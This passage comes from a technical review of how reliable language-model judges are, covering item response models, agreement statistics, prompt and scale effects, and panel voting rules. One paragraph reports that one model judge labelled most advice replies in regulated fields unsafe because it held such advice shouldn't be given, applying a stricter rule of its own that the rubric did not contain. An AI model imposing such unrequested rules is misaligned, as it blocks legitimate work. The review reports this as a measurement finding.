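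All the judges ran on one platform and could write only short replies, so they had no room to reason before scoring. The pre-registration is less certain than usual because Sunkavalli uploaded it to a public archive after collecting the data, and the evidence for its earlier date comes from the project's own records. The audit covers only student essays.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found a difference in the same direction for hate speech, though its terminology obscures this. Nine models answered ten questions about social media comments, and the study placed the models on a scale built from human ratings. All nine labeled comments hateful more readily than the median person did. In the paper's terms, the models are less "severe" than people, because a high score means more hateful and a "severe" rater is therefore one that is reluctant to flag a comment. Among 33 models,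 the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily.

Sachdeva and Boudol also added a term to the Rasch model for each pairing of a judge with a question, which shows differences that a single severity estimate for each judge hides. The models were more likely than expected to say that a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide.

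The answer scale for the violence question also had a problem. Its Rasch thresholds, τ_k, should rise from one step to the next but didn't, so at least one answer option was never the most likely choice for any comment. The models still agreed closely with one another on that question, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem.

### Are the same answers hard for judges and people?

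Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the Rasch model to test whether people and model judges have trouble with the same cases. Seventeen open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, scored 1,600 news summaries from SummEval on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Eight people had scored the same summaries.

The researchers fitted one Rasch model to the human scores and another to the judges' scores. They then calculated a "residual hardness" for each summary on each criterion:

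hardness = average of |actual score − score expected by the model|

The average covers all the raters in the group. A high value means the scores are still surprising after allowing for summary quality, rater severity and criterion difficulty.

The rank correlation between people and the models was 0.37 for their estimates of quality but only 0.09 for their hardness values. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while that for hardness stayed at 0.09. More summaries counted as hard for the models than for people on factual consistency (75% against 51%), but fewer did on coherence (35% against 57%).

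But a surprising score can still be correct. The model gives each summary a single quality value for all four criteria. If a fluent summary contains a false statement, judges that correctly score it high for fluency and low for consistency will produce large residuals. Random variation also lowers the correlation between hardness values, especially when one of them is an average over only three people. The study shows that the judges' unexpected scores mostly fall on different cases from people's, but not that the judges make more mistakes on those cases.

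Cong and colleagues suggest having human reviewers handle the cases that are easy for people but hard for model judges. So far, their predictor identifies these cases with only modest accuracy. Given one such case and one other, it ranks them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reliability figures that depend on the answers

In Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, the rewordings of a prompt play the part of questions in an exam. Seven models scored text and images using an original prompt and three versions of it, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. The study uses a relative of the Rasch model, called the graded response model:

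P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

As before, θ is the quality of the answer. But α, which stood for severity earlier, is now how sharply the score responds to quality, and β_k is the quality at which a score of at least k becomes more likely than not. The four wordings share the same θ, but each has its own α and β_k.

Choi and colleagues required a judge to pass two checks. First, a given score should cover a similarly wide range of quality under every wording. Second, marginal reliability should be at least 0.70, meaning that at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality comes from real differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No model passed both checks on all 20 criteria. On images, every model had a marginal reliability of at least 0.80, but none passed the wording check.

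The comparison with human scores was more useful for deciding what to fix. For the coherence of summaries, the models' estimates of quality rose with the human scores but at a different rate, so recalibration could help. For the visual quality of some edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. The models may have been judging something else, which recalibration would not correct.

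According to Choi and colleagues, low marginal reliability suggests that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. In the essay audit, for example, the dependability of a single run would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.79 if the essays had varied half as much, with no change in the judge. Choi and colleagues' own results also weaken their interpretation, because GPT-4o's reliability rose from 0.57 to 0.95 when they replaced a three-point scale for the naturalness of dialogue with a five-point one.

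Zhu's main target is three statistics that a team can calculate from one set of verdicts without knowing which are right. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist tend to pass or fail together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ p(1 − p) / s²)

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of items, p is the share of answers that pass an item, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no separate term for the judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade 180 artificial science answers against ten-item checklists, with the correct verdicts known in advance. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge was wrong on 4.7% of items. In simulations with that error rate, changing only how much the answers differed moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

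Halo can even raise the coefficient. The judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, and KR-20 was 0.522. It would have averaged 0.470 if the errors had been spread independently.

The other two statistics look like the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions, but they measure something else. These are Zhu's results for a pass mark of five items out of ten:

| | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
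|---|---|---|
| Share of correct pass-or-fail decisions | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Dependability index, Φ(λ) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The judge scores higher on both statistics than a grader that never makes a mistake. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten items as a sample from a larger set, so it counts chance variation in which items are on the checklist as error. It helps a team decide whether the checklist is long enough, but not whether the judge applied it correctly.

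Zhu recommends calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts too and reporting the judge's two error rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. A team without correct verdicts can still vary the wording of its prompt to measure how much the scores depend on it, but this won't show whether the scores are right.

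## How judges treat different items of one rubric

A judge's overall agreement with experts is an average over rubric items, and the same judge can do very well on one item and badly on another.

### Seven questions about psychosis

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. They turned published case descriptions into 16 first-person messages, such as one from a man who believes an impostor has replaced his wife, and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies and settled their disagreements together. Three judges then answered the same questions, one question per call.

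Across all seven questions, Cohen's kappa with the human answers was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen 32B and 0.56 for Kimi K2. On individual questions, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini matched the human answers perfectly on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on that question, but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion.

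The question about professional help lists what counts (therapists, doctors and helplines) and what doesn't (friends and support groups), so a judge only has to check whether the reply mentions something that counts. The question about embellishment covers encouraging the delusion, giving advice in line with it and expanding on it, so the judge has to compare the reply with the user's message. Sympathy about "being watched", for example, counts as expanding on the delusion only if the user never mentioned being watched. Reese and colleagues suggest that the judges did worse on the embellishment question because it is more abstract.

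An uneven mix of answers to a single question can also lower kappa, just as it can lower alpha. The sample is small, and the two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

The overall kappa can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose 90% of replies deserve a "yes" on one item and 10% on another. A judge that ignores the replies and always answers "yes" to the first item and "no" to the second is right 90% of the time. Across both items, half of all answers are "yes", so chance agreement is 0.5 and the judge's kappa is 0.8, even though its kappa on each item is 0.

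### Observable and interpretive items

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about replies from GPT-4o mini. Some were responses to requests involving violence, crime or other overt harm, and others gave advice or made decisions in areas such as credit scoring, visas and hiring. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judges for the English replies, with raw agreement in brackets.

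| Question about the reply | Overt harm | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that judges agree more on items tied to something visible in the text, such as a refusal, than on items that need interpretation, such as cultural sensitivity. When the researchers read one judge's explanations, they found that it sometimes interpreted cultural sensitivity as mentioning local details and sometimes as avoiding stereotypes.

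But the same item can have very different alphas in the two categories, so the item's wording isn't the only cause. Almost none of the advice replies were refusals, so a handful of disagreements lowered alpha to 0.40. Raw agreement on helpfulness was 90% in both categories, so the drop in alpha from 0.78 to 0.19 also comes from the mix of verdicts.

The disagreement about whether advice was safe is real, and much of it may come from a single judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these replies unsafe because it held that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. If five judges called every reply safe and a sixth called four in five unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time, with an alpha of −0.15, not far from the reported figures. Haiku may have seen the same things in the replies as the other judges but applied a different rule. A rubric could settle that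 by stating whether such advice is allowed. The study has no expert labels, so it can't show which judges were right.

The researchers also checked whether each judge gave the same answers when they translated the replies into five other languages or paraphrased them. On the advice replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.86 across languages for refusal but 0.19 for cultural sensitivity. For explanations, the six judges had alphas of 0.63 to 0.97 across languages, but only 0.24 to 0.47 across paraphrases. Vishnubhotla and colleagues count this as inconsistency, but judges may have been right to change some answers, because some paraphrases compressed the reply or left its verdict implicit, which could have removed the explanation.

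Two other studies also found that agreement between judges varied. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two judges graded 26 answers about research papers. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 on whether the answer combined at least two papers, an item with a countable definition, and 0.04 on "groundedness", the most holistic item. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, found that agreement between three judges on factual correctness depended on the task, with an alpha of 0.68 for question answering and 0.55 for summaries.

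Rewriting a vague item may not fix it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but did not make them agree more with people. A rewrite can also make an item easier to check but no longer a test of what it was meant to measure. For example, a reply that endorses a delusion and then gives a helpline number still passes the item on professional help.

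### What a judge perceives and what it values

Haiku's verdicts on advice raise the question of how often judges see the same qualities in an answer but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with pairwise comparisons. It distinguishes perception, how a judge compares two answers on single attributes such as clarity or correctness, from prioritization, how much each attribute counts towards the judge's choice. Twenty-one judges chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, they decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, with the answers shown in both orders.

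To estimate a judge's priorities, the researchers predicted its choices from its own attribute judgments:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer the judge found to have more of an attribute, and each w is the weight of that attribute. The constant b is any general leaning towards A, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights describe a judge's choices and may not match how the model makes them.

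Pairs of judges agreed on an average of 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. These averages exclude two judges with severe position bias. In one case, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated plan A more insightful.

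The judges' priorities differed. Cao and colleagues found that two judges chose different winners in 14.5% of cases where they agreed on every attribute for which both had a stable answer (at least 20 attributes). Each judge's attribute weights were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.61. For example, Gemma 4 31B weighted instruction-following above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

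The 85.9% figure overstates how uniformly judges perceive the attributes. It counts an attribute only if each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, which removes many of the hard comparisons. It also averages over attributes on which agreement varies widely. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful in 91.5% of cases, but on which was more factually accurate in only 64.2% (chance would give 50%). Part of that low figure is a selection effect, because judges who choose different winners will tend to have disagreed on any attribute that largely decides the winner. Even so, judges often disagree about which answer is more accurate, as well as about how much accuracy matters.

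The 91.5% for harmfulness is compatible with the near-zero alpha for safety in the study of advice, because a judge needs a threshold to decide whether one answer is safe but not to choose the more harmful of two.

If the disagreement comes from the weights, a team can set them itself. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to reference labels, which were mostly human preferences. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was smaller, at 4.0 points, without one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style. They also tried naming the six most important attributes in a rubric and letting the judge weigh them. For three of the four judges tested, this helped less than fitting weights for the same six attributes, and for the fourth the two methods were about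 equal.

### One item per call or the whole rubric

Grading each item in a separate call reduced halo in the essay audit, but it doesn't always make the verdicts more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared this method with grading the whole rubric in one call, on 5,003 item verdicts in nine sets drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. Three of the cheaper judges graded everything both ways.

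| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy with the whole rubric, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Verdicts that differed between the methods | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differed when the whole-rubric run was repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Cost of one item per call, relative to the whole rubric | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

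The third row comes from grading about a tenth of the answers a second time. Switching the grading method changed more verdicts than a rerun did, but the changes mostly cancelled out. Only 4 of the 27 pairings of judge and set showed a difference in accuracy larger than chance would explain. Grading the whole rubric at once raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini by about 6 points each on essays by learners of English. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. The two runs were eight days apart, so an update to a model could account for some of the differences.

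The essay results also show how unevenly one judge can treat the items of a single rubric. Here is how often Luna gave the same score as the human label on a five-level scale:

| Essay trait | One item per call | Whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Random guessing would match about 20% of the labels, so Luna did worse than chance on three of the traits when it scored one item per call. It scored too severely, with essay scores averaging 1.28 levels below the human labels. With the whole rubric in one call, the gap shrank to 1.05 levels, so some of the gain in accuracy probably came from milder scoring. The judges look somewhat more severe than they are because nearly half of the human labels were averages halfway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up.

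*RubricEval* (2026), whose items check whether an answer followed instructions, found a clearer advantage for separate calls. Using one item per call raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% for a Qwen judge and from 70.4% to 82.2% for a GPT judge. The models and tasks differ from those in the other study, so the conflict may come from either. A team can compare both methods on a sample of its own labelled answers before paying for the extra calls.

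### Wrong in the same places

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is mainly about decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Because they work so differently from language-model judges, one might expect them to make different mistakes, in which case each kind of judge could correct the other.

The study tested whether three language-model judges repeat the errors that a decision model called Jev made most confidently. It took 12 of these errors from each of the seven sets that mostly use graded scales, 84 in total. The judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, 50.3% would have done so. The researchers calculated this baseline from how often each judge gives the same wrong answer on other cases with the same item and the same correct label, so it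 already allows for a shared tendency to score too low. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the judges repeated the wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, against a baseline of 47.9%.

Jev's less confident errors overlapped less with the other judges' errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the share that the other judges repeated was 9 to 34 percentage points above the baseline, depending on the set.

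Some of these shared errors may be faults in the labels or the rubric. Jev made 72 confident errors on answers with several human raters, and in 62 of those cases the raters disagreed with each other. The study also suggests, but didn't test, that the raters followed conventions missing from its rubric texts. If so, every judge that follows the text will differ from the raters in the same way, and rewriting the item would help more than replacing the judge. Adding judges helps little when their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

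### When every item must pass

Errors on different items can also occur together in the same answer, which matters when an answer has to pass every item. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on professional spreadsheets, uses this rule to rank models and has 791 items across 70 tasks.

Suppose a judge wrongly fails each sound item with probability f, and its errors are independent. A fully sound answer with n items then passes with probability

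(1 − f)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly fails 3% of sound items and its errors are independent, a sound answer passes all ten items of a rubric with probability 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. When an answer must pass every item, the judge therefore rejects about 26% of sound answers.

| Sound items wrongly failed | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% pass | 90% pass | 82% pass |
| 3% | 86% pass | 74% pass | 54% pass |
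| 5% | 77% pass | 60% pass | 36% pass |

Under this rule, the judge also catches some faulty answers by accident. Suppose one of the ten items is faulty and the judge notices it 80% of the time. The answer passes only if the judge misses the fault and raises no false alarm on the other nine items, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.97⁹, or 15%. The judge therefore fails 85% of such answers, some of them only because of a false alarm on another item.

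*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared this kind of calculation with real verdicts. Across 12 versions of a rubric, multiplying the items' pass rates predicted, to within 2 percentage points, the share of correct reports that passed. This is limited evidence that the items are independent, because several of the rubrics passed nearly all or nearly none of the correct reports, and correlation between items can't change the result much in either case. The choice of items affected the pass rate far more than the choice of judge. Every judge passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports with a hand-written checklist and at most 4.2% with an automatically generated one.

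If false alarms tend to fall on the same answers, a larger share of sound answers passes. With ten items and a 3% false-alarm rate on each, that share can range from 70%, if no answer gets more than one false alarm, to 97%, if all ten items always fail together. A halo effect would put the share between these limits. Suppose one sound answer in ten makes a bad impression, and the judge wrongly fails 21% of the items on those answers but only 1% on the rest. The false-alarm rate still averages 3% per item, but 82% of sound answers pass.

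Correlated misses let more faulty answers through than independent ones. Suppose an answer has three faulty items and the judge misses each one 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the judge misses all three in 0.8% of cases. If they always coincide, that rises to 20%. A judge that tends to overlook errors in fluent writing could therefore pass seriously flawed answers much more often than its error rate on single items suggests.

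Errors on single items also matter less when the answer would have failed anyway. In the legal study by Drozdov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made 43 errors on single items, but only 6 of its 45 verdicts on whole responses differed from the attorneys'.

A team can measure the effect on its own rubric by running the judge on answers that experts consider fully sound. If more answers pass every item than the product of the item pass rates predicts, the false alarms are clustering on the same answers. If too few pass, each item's false-alarm rate shows which items are rejecting sound answers. Zhu recommends reporting this rate together with the item's miss rate. One badly worded item that fails 26% of sound answers rejects as many of them as ten items that each independently fail 3%.

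## Changing the prompt, the scale or the number of judges

Researchers can test a judge's set-up by changing one part of it and having the judge grade the same answers again. Some changes help a judge tell faulty answers from sound ones, but many only make it stricter, more lenient or less stable.

### Rewording the instruction

A judge should give the same verdict whether the prompt asks if a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge graded every item under two wordings of the instruction, twice per wording. The result is the difference between two rates of agreement:

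ΔJSS = (share of verdicts that match across wordings) − (share that match when the wording is repeated)

JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. A ΔJSS of 0 means that rewording changes no more verdicts than a rerun does, and −0.10 means that rewording lowers agreement by 10 percentage points more than a rerun does.

| Task | What the judge decides | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
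| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | −0.057 |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | −0.045 |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat effects smaller than 0.02 as negligible. After allowing for the fact that judges from the same developer tend to behave alike, they could confirm a larger effect only for coherence and factuality. The five-point scale explains much of the coherence result. When they grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", ΔJSS for coherence shrank to −0.074.

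An unstable judge can look insensitive to wording. Suppose a new wording lowers two judges' pass rates by 20 percentage points. The first judge always repeats its verdict when rerun with the same wording, and the new wording changes 20% of its verdicts from pass to fail. Its ΔJSS is −0.20. The second judge passes every item 60% of the time under the old wording and 40% under the new one. Its verdicts on the same item match in 52% of pairs of runs with the same wording and 48% of pairs with different wordings, so its ΔJSS is only −0.04.

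The coherence results include an example of this. Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict on 100% of reruns and 66.8% of rewordings, compared with 67.0% and 61.6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's ΔJSS is much closer to 0, but its verdicts were no more consistent under a new wording. The averages in the table therefore leave out judges that gave the same verdict on less than 90% of reruns.

The way a team calls the judge can also affect its consistency. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the coherence items in batches of fifty through agent software, its agreement between reruns fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A team should therefore measure consistency in the software it will use for the evaluation.

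ΔJSS doesn't show whether the changed verdicts became stricter or more lenient. It also relies on the paired instructions meaning the same thing, which no independent reviewer confirmed.

### The scoring scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Raters could use fractions on every scale. The researchers used the intraclass correlation to compare the students' average score for each item with the models' average. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls when one group consistently scores lower than the other.

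| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Agreement among the six male students | Agreement among the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.904 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.898 | 0.947 |

The 0–5 scale had the best overall result, but it was only 0.013 ahead of 0–100 and led on only four of the six benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale did better (0.570 against 0.517). The weak overall result for 0–10 may also be due more to the students than to the models. The students changed scales too, and the men among them agreed with one another less on 0–10, while the models agreed slightly more.

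Vaugrante and Hagendorff avoided this problem by keeping the human scores on a 1–7 scale and changing only the judges' scale. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Once their ratings were converted to the 1–7 scale, the models' average error per sentence was 0.44 points with the finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) and 0.55 with the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3).

The −3 to 3 scale caused most of the problems. Judges using it rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint. Prompts that explained what each score meant reduced this overrating. The two studies disagree about whether finer scales help, and the differences are small. Defining the scores clearly is therefore probably more useful than searching for the best scale.

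### Requiring evidence

A judge may interpret a rubric differently from one answer to the next, or give a score that nothing in the text supports. RULERS, a method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tries to prevent both in three steps:

1. **Fix the rubric.** A language model turns the rubric into a 20-item checklist, with rules for what counts as evidence. The judge then uses this same checklist for every text.
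2. **Grade with quotations.** The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and quotes the text in support. Where possible, a program checks that each quotation appears in the sentence the judge cites. The marks become a score for each trait, such as organisation. If five items get 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the trait earns 6 of 10 points, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.
3. **Match the human scale.** A regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts combines the trait scores. A further adjustment gives the results the same distribution as the human scores.

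The table shows weighted kappa with human scores when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

| Method | Student essays | Summaries | Essays by learners of English | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no checklist | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One score, calibrated as in step 3 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without quotations | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Full RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

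Calibration alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. Some of the rest may also come from the regression, which can weight several trait scores in RULERS but has only one score as input in the second row. The quotations add 0.02 to 0.05, which is roughly the size of the standard errors, so their benefit is uncertain.

RULERS also gave similar results when Hong and colleagues reordered or paraphrased the rubric, so it seems to improve consistency. There is less evidence that it helps a judge notice errors. The program can confirm that a quotation exists but not that it justifies the mark, and a judge can't quote something that was left out. RULERS used about 4,800 tokens per student essay, compared with 1,400 for a single direct score.

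### Stricter prompts and longer reasoning

Detailed prompts mostly moved the judges' threshold and hardly changed their accuracy when Vaugrante and Hagendorff had them check answers to very hard questions. Misses made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, which added detailed rules and examples. For a judge with the average accuracy of 96.5%, which makes about 21 errors on the 600 answers, this would be equivalent to going from 17 misses and 4 false alarms to 11 misses and 10 false alarms.

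Examples in the prompt can also shift a judge's threshold for accepting an answer. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested several sets of worked examples with a model that judged answers about videos. A set of mostly acceptable answers raised the judge's acceptance rate by about 27 points on one benchmark and 16 on another, compared with less one-sided sets. Sets with an even mix or more rejections than acceptances kept the rate within 2.5 points of the human rate, though the study didn't test sets skewed heavily towards rejection.

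Such shifts occur on clear answers as well as borderline ones. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that making a safety rubric more lenient changed judges' verdicts on 34% to 78% of ambiguous items and 30% to 68% of clear ones.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in models answering requests rather than judging answers. The type of system prompt explained 29% of the variation in c (the threshold) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in d′ (discrimination).

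More reasoning sometimes improves discrimination, mainly in judges that did little reasoning before. Fox and colleagues ran the same prompt on 151 pairs of complete and incomplete clinical notes, and the judge's score rose from 0.546 with no reasoning to 0.669 with high reasoning effort. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement stayed at 84% from default to high effort, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7 to $29.

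Vaugrante and Hagendorff also saw no effect on accuracy or leniency when they lowered reasoning effort from medium to low. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) suggests one reason: larger judges are already more accurate without reasoning, so they have less to gain from it.

Showing a judge the reasoning behind an answer is a different change, and it can make the judge much more lenient. In one test in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate from 63.8% to 93.6% and lowered its agreement with the correct verdicts from 54.6% to 41.2%. The study's figures imply these rates:

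| Qwen3-8B as judge | Without the reasoning | With the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Error sensitivity | 43% | 9% |
| False-alarm rate | 24% | 1% |
| d′ | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| c | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Agreement fell because about 64% of the answers were faulty and the judge now passed nearly everything. It was still poor at telling faulty answers from good ones, but no worse than before. A stricter threshold might therefore recover much of the lost agreement, if the judge can return a score instead of a pass or fail.

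### Larger and newer models

Replacing the model is a bigger change than rewriting its prompt, but it doesn't always improve the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

In 18 tests comparing neighbouring models on the three datasets of pairwise comparisons, only two improvements remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader set, Qwen3 32B scored 76.9%, slightly below the 1.7B model's 77.9%. No MiniMax release differed from its neighbour by more than 2.2 points.

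The larger and newer judges were more consistent when the order of the answers changed. Swapping the order changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, but 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets, even when Yang and colleagues included two reference models from other developers.

### Three rules for a panel

A panel of judges needs a rule for combining verdicts. An any-fail rule fails an answer if at least one judge fails it, an all-fail rule only if every judge does, and a majority rule if more than half do. The label "unanimous" can be confusing. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) uses it for panels in which every judge must accept a piece of code, which is an any-fail rule because one rejection fails the code.

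Suppose three judges each catch 70% of faulty answers and raise false alarms on 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. An any-fail panel, which rejects an answer if any judge does, misses a faulty answer only if all three judges miss it, so it catches 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3% of faulty answers. But it passes a sound answer only if all three judges do, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. A majority vote catches 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of faulty answers.

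| Rule | Faults caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70.0% | 5.0% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Any-fail | 97.3% | 14.3% | 3.00 | −0.43 |
| Majority | 78.4% | 0.7% | 3.23 | 0.83 |
| All-fail | 34.3% | 0.01% | 3.26 | 2.03 |

All three rules improve discrimination by a similar amount, because each judge adds independent information. They differ mainly in their thresholds. A majority rule reduces both kinds of error, while an any-fail rule catches far more faults but also raises more false alarms.

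Tests of real panels show the same trade-off. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, any-fail panels of four or five judges rarely accepted bad code but also accepted less of the good code. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had three judges decide whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or conflicted. In 27 cases of conflicting evidence, a majority wrongly chose one side, and in 13 of those, one judge had reported the conflict but was outvoted. A rule that reported a conflict whenever any judge did caught 89.3% of conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67%, compared with 78% for direct verdicts.

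A panel can also use a threshold between these rules. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 judges that individually tended to pass invalid outputs. Majority voting had an error of up to 14.8% across six models with human-annotated outputs. Rejecting an output when at least four judges voted "invalid" reduced the largest error to 2.8%. If the judges were too strict, the panel would instead need to require more "invalid" votes to reject an output.

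### Why shared errors shrink the gain

The gains above depend on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose instead that all three judges share a single verdict on a fraction ρ of answers and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then ρ.

| Faults caught / false alarms | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-fail | 97.3% / 14.3% | 86.4% / 10.6% | 71.4% / 5.5% |
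| Majority | 78.4% / 0.7% | 75.0% / 2.4% | 70.4% / 4.8% |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.95, the panel is hardly better than a single judge. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar. Combining five votes from Qwen3 1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

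Correlations between different models are lower but still substantial. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, across 21 combinations of model and prompt. It estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth with this formula:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

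With n = 21 and an overall average ρ of 0.36, the result is about 2.6. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A judge from another model family is therefore usually more useful than another prompt for the same model.

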